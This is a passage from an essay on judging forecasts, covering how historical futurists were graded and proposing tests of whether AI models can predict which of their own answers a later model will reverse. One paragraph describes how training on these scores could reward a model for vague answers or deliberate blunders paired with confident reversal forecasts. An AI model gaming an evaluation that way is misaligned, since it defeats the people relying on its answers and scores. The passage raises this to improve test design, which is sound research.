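More evidence would not have settled that argument, because it was about what Heinlein meant. Hindsight can make such arguments worse by suggesting meanings the author never had in mind. The designer Buckminster Fuller predicted a realistic accounting system for wealth, based on energy. Some people now say he foresaw Bitcoin, because producing bitcoins uses electricity. Luu says the system Fuller described in the interview is nothing like Bitcoin.

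A forecast's score also depends on when it is graded. Clarke's 1986 book says that engineers are working on computers that program computers, and that thousands of programmers will have to retrain. Arb marked this forecast wrong for 2019, which was reasonable in 2022. A grader in 2026, when AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, might call it a near miss.

Scorers also have to decide whether to credit a forecast that was right for the wrong reason. Dixon correctly predicted that people would back up their data online. He thought they would have to, because copying a hard drive would take thousands of floppy disks. But larger portable disks were already on sale, and people chose online backups for convenience. Luu still counted the forecast as correct. An evaluator who reads the foundation's ten pages will often face the same choice, and could reasonably report both that clean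 air was the better plan and that most of the argument for it was wrong.

The foundation can prevent some of these disputes by having its model write the plan more precisely. "Cleaner air is the better investment" invites the sort of argument people had over Heinlein's radar net. That sort of argument is much less likely if the claim is "Schools with filters will have at least 10% fewer respiratory infections in 2031 than similar schools without them."

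### Forecasting the world and forecasting one's own errors

Someone can be good at predicting events without knowing which of his predictions will fail. We can test whether he knows only if he said beforehand how confident he was in each one, and most of these forecasters didn't. Karnofsky did not ask Arb to record the three writers' confidence. He cared more about whether they could be right about something surprising, and suspected that the norms of the time discouraged people from expressing uncertainty.

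A few forecasters commented on their own limits. Toffler told readers of *Future Shock* (1970) to read every "will" as though "probably" or "in my opinion" came before it. This general warning is honest, but it applies equally to every sentence in the book, so it can't help anyone decide which ones to doubt. Heinlein was more specific. He predicted that by 2000 people would know a great deal about how the brain functions, but said he did not expect them to have solved the mystery of how matter becomes aware of itself. He was right not to expect that. But this was a forecast about science, and he didn't indicate which of his confident claims about space travel might be wrong.

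Kahn and Wiener's two lists come closer to a forecast of their own errors. If they agreed with 90% to 95% of the estimates, then on Muehlhauser's reading they expected five to ten of the first 100 forecasts to fail. About 55 did, so they badly underestimated how often they would be wrong. But by separating 100 "very likely" innovations from 25 "less likely" ones, they also predicted where failures would be more common, and they could still have been right about that. Albright's 45% success rate covers only the first list, so checking this would require the same judges to grade both. If, for example, 45% of the first list and only 20% of the second came true, Kahn and Wiener would have known something about where they were more likely to be wrong.

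Gordon and Helmer said the most about where their study might fail, and their record is mixed. They warned that the results were sensitive to ambiguous questions, a problem that soon becomes clear when grading their items. They also recorded their "surprise" that the other experts hadn't rejected one panellist's forecast that armies would use control over gravity to lift enemy troops off the ground. In effect, they correctly predicted one place where their panels' work would fail.

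Their main warning was that such a study could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs and had to concentrate on what people could extrapolate from the present. That method should have worked for population, which had plenty of data and a clear trend, but the experts' date for 8 billion people was nearly 80 years too late. Kelvin had done better in 1900, when he named two specific problems in physics that later turned out to matter.

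In his 1981 book *2081*, the physicist Gerard O'Neill reviewed earlier futurists and concluded that they had expected too much social change and too little technological change. Space travel in particular had come faster than most of them predicted. He corrected for this by making bold forecasts about space, including many space colonies by about 2010. Luu found no correct forecasts among those of O'Neill's that have come due. Earlier futurists had indeed underestimated technological change, but by the time O'Neill wrote, the mistake to avoid was overestimating it.

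## How a self-forecast could be elicited and scored

Researchers could test self-forecasts without waiting for 2036. A language model can flag which of a thousand answers are doubtful in an afternoon, and stronger models that could judge those answers usually appear within a year. The mid-century futurists left almost no record of which of their own predictions they doubted.

### A test with successive models

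The test needs an earlier model, a later model and a set of questions:

1. The earlier model answers each question and sets out its argument in numbered steps.
2. It states the probability that a named later model will reverse the answer, and marks the step it considers weakest.
3. The later model answers the question itself before it sees the earlier answer. It then reads that answer, gives its credence in the conclusion and names the worst mistake in the argument. It never sees the forecast.
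4. The researchers score the forecast against the verdict.

The researchers have to define a reversal beforehand, for example as a credence of 0.5 or lower in the conclusion. They also have to say which model will judge, since a strong judge will probably reverse more answers than a weak one. If the judge doesn't exist yet, they can set a rule for choosing it, such as "the model at the top of this ranking on 1 December 2027".

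A quicker version, which would give results within days, uses an old model whose weights anyone can still download and one of today's models as the judge. The old model's training data contains nothing about the judge, so the researchers would have to describe the judge to it.

Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. The judge should rule on each item several times. If its verdict differs from its usual one in 10% of reruns, even a forecaster who knew the usual verdict on every item could not expect a Brier score below 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A different model of the same age should also forecast the reversals, using only the written answers. If it does just as well, the first model's forecasts may still be useful, but they don't show that the model has special knowledge of itself.

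None of the experiments on language models described in earlier sections has this design. Naphade and colleagues had models predict what they would answer after more reasoning, and Baig and colleagues had models judge proposals, but nobody forecast those judgments. Someone may have run the test without publishing it, perhaps inside an AI company.

### Scoring ten answers

Here are ten invented answers about pandemic spending, with the earlier model's forecasts and the later model's verdicts:

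| Answer | Stated chance of reversal | Reversed? | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockpile masks for hospital staff | 0.05 | No | 0.0025 |
| Buy filters from two suppliers | 0.05 | No | 0.0025 |
| Test wastewater in large cities | 0.10 | No | 0.01 |
| Store vaccines in several countries | 0.10 | No | 0.01 |
| Filters will last five years | 0.20 | Yes | 0.64 |
| Equip schools before offices | 0.20 | No | 0.04 |
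| Spend nothing on ultraviolet lamps | 0.30 | No | 0.09 |
| Schools will maintain filters unaided | 0.40 | Yes | 0.36 |
| Put most of the money into clean air | 0.60 | No | 0.36 |
| Filters will cut infections by a fifth | 0.70 | Yes | 0.09 |

The squared errors average 0.16, which is the earlier model's Brier score. The later model reversed three answers in ten, so a forecaster who always stated 0.3 would have scored 0.21. The earlier model did about 24% better than that.

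That baseline is slightly unfair to the model, because nobody knew the rate of 0.3 beforehand. A baseline that used the rate from an earlier batch would be fairer. If that rate had been 0.4, the baseline would have scored 0.22.

Ten items are far too few, though. If the later model had upheld the last answer, the model's score would have been 0.20 and the baseline's 0.16, so a single verdict decides which has the better score. *the forecasting proficiency test* says it takes on the order of 100 questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one. *AI Forecasting Evaluation*, a post by someone who builds forecasting bots, suggests nearer 200, which would give an 80% chance of telling a perfect forecaster from one whose probabilities are off by an average of 12.5 percentage points. A test of self-forecasts may need more, because one blind spot could cause several reversals.

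The researchers can score the marked steps only on the answers that the later model reversed. Suppose each argument has five steps, and the later model blamed the marked step in two of three reversals. Random marking would do at least that well about 10% of the time, so this would be weak evidence that the earlier model can identify the weak steps in its own arguments.

Training a model on these Brier scores would reward it for giving answers whose verdicts are easy to predict, even if the answers are bad. The model could give an answer that nobody could reject, such as "clean air may help in some settings". It would score just as well by making an obvious blunder and forecasting a 0.99 chance of reversal. A developer would have to reward good answers separately, or finalize the answers before training the forecasts.

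### Agreement with the successor and truth

A good score on this test shows that a model can predict its successor's verdicts, but not that it knows which of its own answers are false. If the two models share mistakes, the earlier one can score well while failing to recognize many of its false answers.

Suppose researchers use 100 questions with known answers, and get these results:

| | Later model upholds the answer | Later model reverses it |
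| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer is true | 65 | 5 |
| Answer is false | 10 | 20 |

A forecaster who knew exactly which 25 answers the later model would reverse would have a perfect Brier score of 0 against the verdicts. If the same forecasts were scored on which answers are actually false, 15 would be wrong and the score would be 0.15. A forecaster who knew exactly which 30 answers were false would score 0 against the truth and 0.15 against the verdicts. So if researchers score only against verdicts, a model that has learned to predict the later model's errors will score better than one that correctly identifies every false answer.

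Bots that learn to match a crowd have the same limitation. *AI Forecasting Evaluation* points out that a bot could score perfectly on agreement by copying the crowd's forecast, but such a bot could never do better than the crowd.

The remedy is to ask the model for both the chance that its answer is false and the chance that the later model will reverse it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a similar method for human forecasters, called "shadowing", which pairs each question that will take years to settle with one about what other good forecasters will say. Scores on the paired questions arrive quickly, but the paper recommends caution because they are imperfect measures of accuracy. With both numbers, the foundation could also see where the model predicts that the later model will be wrong. If the model gave a 40% chance that its answer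 is false but a 10% chance of reversal, a favourable verdict might be only weak evidence that the answer is true.

### Mathematics as a test bed

To score both numbers, researchers need hard questions whose answers they can check without relying on the later model. Mathematics now supplies many of them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the intended problem.

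An earlier model could write proofs in ordinary prose, forecast which ones its successor will reject, and mark the weakest step in each. The successor would judge the prose, and Lean would settle whether the theorem had been proved. (A sound theorem can still have a faulty prose proof, so the Lean version has to follow the same steps.)

The release also overturned things that experts believed but had never proved. The method taught in school multiplies two *n*-digit numbers in about *n*² steps. In 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published one that needs only about *n* log *n*. OpenAI's new algorithm needs about *n*(log *n*)^(1−ε), where ε is 2^(−182). The difference would never show up on a real computer. But Harvey writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) that experts widely believed *n* log *n* to be the best possible, and he regards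 the improvement as enormous by the standards of the field.

Harvey's note also shows him trying to judge work he cannot fully understand. He is one of the few people who fully understand the 2021 algorithm. After two weeks of hard work, mostly spent questioning Claude Fable 5.1 about the new paper, he understood a small part of it and found the result plausible. He wrote that a formal proof would greatly increase his confidence. OpenAI's November result on the Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing, has such a proof. Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that an outsider has rebuilt and rechecked the proof.

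Other famous beliefs were tested in the same weeks, with mixed results. For decades, many researchers conjectured that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers could grow at a rate arbitrarily close to *n*². *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's result that the true exponent is 9/4. The Riemann hypothesis turned out to be true, as most mathematicians expected.

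*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) comes closer to giving a failure rate than three famous cases can, because it ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and about a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share in OpenAI's release as among the AI results (78 of 372, or 21%).

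A forecaster could use these figures as a starting point. For a well-known conjecture, the chance of a verdict within six months would be about 32%, and the chance that a verdict, if reached, is a counterexample would be about 20%. Multiplying them gives about a 6% chance of a refutation in that time. A forecast of 20% would overlook the fact that most problems on the list are still open.

I would not lean on the 6% for long.

 

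The share of counterexamples is a poor measure of how often experts were wrong. The new multiplication algorithm reversed a common belief without being a counterexample in the usual sense, and a counterexample to a conjecture that everyone already doubted doesn't show that experts were wrong. The rate of resolution is also changing very fast. Before 2026, at most four of the top 100 were resolved in any year, so a forecast based on that history in January 2026 would have been far too low. The rate also depends on the list. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the 372 in the release are about 9% of them. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls the rate of solving problems from existing lists a crude metric.

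These figures also describe mathematicians' guesses, whereas a self-forecast is about a conclusion the forecaster has argued for. The number of new proofs that failed is more relevant. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. If each proof belonged to a different problem, the revision rate is just under 5%, or under 1% counting only withdrawals. Both rates will rise as more people read the papers.

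Success at self-forecasting in mathematics would not show that a model can predict revisions that come from new evidence, such as ten more years of trials in schools. A model could be excellent at spotting gaps in its proofs but have no idea how likely the next trial is to contradict its estimate of transmission.

### Forecasting a researcher's conclusions

The closest experiment with people took place in 2019. *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes how forecasters predicted the conclusions of Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books. She took ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of the Industrial Revolution. One was that Britain's legal climate was more favourable to industry than continental Europe's.

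Van Nostrand spent three minutes on each claim and wrote down, as a range of probabilities, the credence she expected to have after ten more hours of research. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after researching a claim for about 45 minutes. As in Hanson's lottery, they didn't know which claims she would research. A random draw chose eight, and she spent six hours on them in total.

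She could use the sources forecasters had found, but the organisers had removed the forecasters' opinions and probabilities. After reaching her conclusions, she saw everything and could change her mind, but she never did. She later spent three more hours on each of two claims and reread her notes on the rest after a week. Her answers stayed much the same.

The organisers scored predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome, so 0 is perfect and lower numbers are worse. The combined forecast of 19 people, recruited from a mailing list of people interested in forecasting experiments, scored about −0.5, roughly the score for giving 70% to something that happens. A group of paid online workers scored about −4, roughly the score for giving it 5%.

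Van Nostrand's own first estimates also scored about −4. They were self-forecasts, since she was predicting what she would conclude after more research, and they scored far worse than other people's predictions of her conclusions. She had spent only three minutes on each, while the forecasters had much longer and collected evidence that she later used. The organisers suspect that much of the forecasters' advantage came from being less certain, because averaging several people's ranges produces a wider one. Even so, she badly underestimated how much her estimates would change, despite having good judgement and full access to her own thoughts.

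The forecasts cost about 20% more than having Van Nostrand do the research, counting the value of everyone's time. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* puts the return on each dollar spent on forecasting at about 72% of the return on paying her directly, so the forecasters supplied roughly 87% as much information as she did. Most of that information came from the first two predictions on each question, and using only those would presumably have cost much less.

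The organisers call this an exploration, as it had only eight claims and one judge. They added the online workers after the main experiment and didn't tell them who the judge was. This makes the comparison unfair, but its result fits the idea that predicting a verdict takes some knowledge of the judge. Nobody checked the verdicts against an independent account of the Industrial Revolution, and the calculation of value assumed that Van Nostrand was unbiased. The organisers proposed that future versions also ask forecasters for their own beliefs. A forecaster who predicts the judge accurately but disagrees with her may know something she doesn't.

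### When the verdict is years away

Van Nostrand's forecasters learned their scores within weeks. If most questions never get a verdict, or don't get one until 2036, forecasters have less reason to work hard.

If a forecaster will do careful work for an expected payment of $100, and the evaluator judges only one answer in 50, the prize for a judged answer has to be $5,000. This costs the organisers nothing extra on average, since they pay for only one answer in 50. But they do have to offer more if payment is delayed or uncertain. At 5% interest, $100 in ten years is worth about $61 today, and a forecaster who sees only a 50% chance that anyone will still be paying in 2036 will value it at about $31. Even organisers who fully intend to pay would then have to promise about $326 for the forecaster to value it at $100 today.

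Markets have a similar problem, because traders would rather not lock up their money for a decade. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* argues that long-range markets are thinly traded and badly priced as a result. As evidence, it reports that across nine questions about American democracy, the typical market moved only three percentage points while experts' ratings fell 14 points out of 100. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak, because a rating of how democratic a country is now isn't the probability of a future event.

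An AI system doesn't need a prize, but its developers need outcomes to train it on, and those would arrive just as late.

The wait for a verdict can be divided into shorter ones. *Iterative Prediction Markets* proposes a chain of yearly markets in which each forecasts the next one's result and only the last settles on the event itself. It suggests that software could create such markets every month. If every market is priced correctly, the martingale property makes today's price equal the expected final result. The test with two models could be one link in a similar chain, in which the 2026 model forecasts the 2027 model's forecast, and so on until the evaluator of 2036.

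Small errors can build up along the chain. Suppose each yearly forecast is, on average, two percentage points higher than the one that follows it. Over ten links, today's forecast ends up 20 points too high. Scoring each link separately would hardly reveal this, since an error of 0.02 adds only 0.0004 to a squared-error score. In a monthly chain of 120 links, an average error of one sixth of a point would produce the same total error. The only way to measure the drift is to wait until some chains end and compare their first forecasts with the verdicts.

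A second method, reciprocal scoring, requires no verdict. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide forecasters with strong track records into two teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and report honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

One study randomly assigned people to different scoring methods. Those scored on predicting other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people with no such incentive. In another study, top forecasters estimated how 13 government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States and ranked the policies. The foundation's question is of this kind.

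The method can fail if forecasters coordinate on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. Each outcome is stable because anyone who alone changes their answer loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and expect to reach the same answer by doing it themselves, their best choice is to do it too.

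Private information is a harder problem for self-forecasts. Someone who has read an important article in an obscure language will leave it out of her forecast if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, which are more likely to include someone who has found the article. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. Fifty copies of one AI model would be much more likely to all miss it, because they don't search independently.

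A model's main advantage in forecasting its own revision is private information about which of its steps were shaky. Reciprocal scoring gives it a reason to ignore that information unless the other team can see it too. It also gives forecasters no reason to use an idea that the other team won't have thought of. The method suits a panel of outsiders forecasting how a recommendation will fare, but is a poor way to get a self-forecast from the model that wrote the recommendation.

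### How far skill at forecasting events carries over

AI systems are now about as good as the best people at forecasting ordinary events. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten judged them too close to call, with machines perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere. In Metaculus's spring tournament of about 50 questions, people took the first two places and an AI system came third. On Metaculus's scale, a projection put the best systems at about 31 and professional forecasters at 36. The systems were gaining 0.9 points a month, so they would catch up around the end of the year.

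AI forecasting has also improved steadily on larger sets of questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro forecast them with a Brier score of 0.134 (lower is better), while GPT-5 scored 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179. About 29% of the events happened, so always answering 29% would have scored about 0.21.

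AI agents also looked up the outcomes. An expert who checked 100 of their answers found two that were wrong and two questions that the agents should have cancelled. The questions were about published facts, so a later evaluator of strategy will presumably make more errors.

There is much less evidence about distant or unusual questions. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a top human forecaster's was 5 to 10%. All three would do well under reciprocal scoring, but nobody will know until 2040 whether they were right. The same systems put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with strict verification, at 1% and 2.2%. Astral Codex Ten, which supports the idea, decided that the question was too unlike the ones such systems are good at.

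Forecasting one's own revision differs from those questions. An election forecaster can use polls, past elections and other people's forecasts, but a model judging its own new recommendation has no comparable evidence unless someone has recorded how similar recommendations fared. A reversal also depends on the forecaster's own blind spots, unlike an election result. And to predict the verdict of a much stronger successor, a model has to predict AI progress. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI experts have outperformed top general forecasters on that subject.

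Some of the skill of forecasting ordinary events should carry over to forecasting reversals. A model that is good at working from base rates would probably make good use of a table of past reversals. The successive-model test could measure how much of the rest carries over. Researchers would take a dozen models with known scores on ordinary events, have each forecast the reversals of its own answers, and check whether the best event forecasters also improve the most on a baseline that always predicts the average reversal rate.
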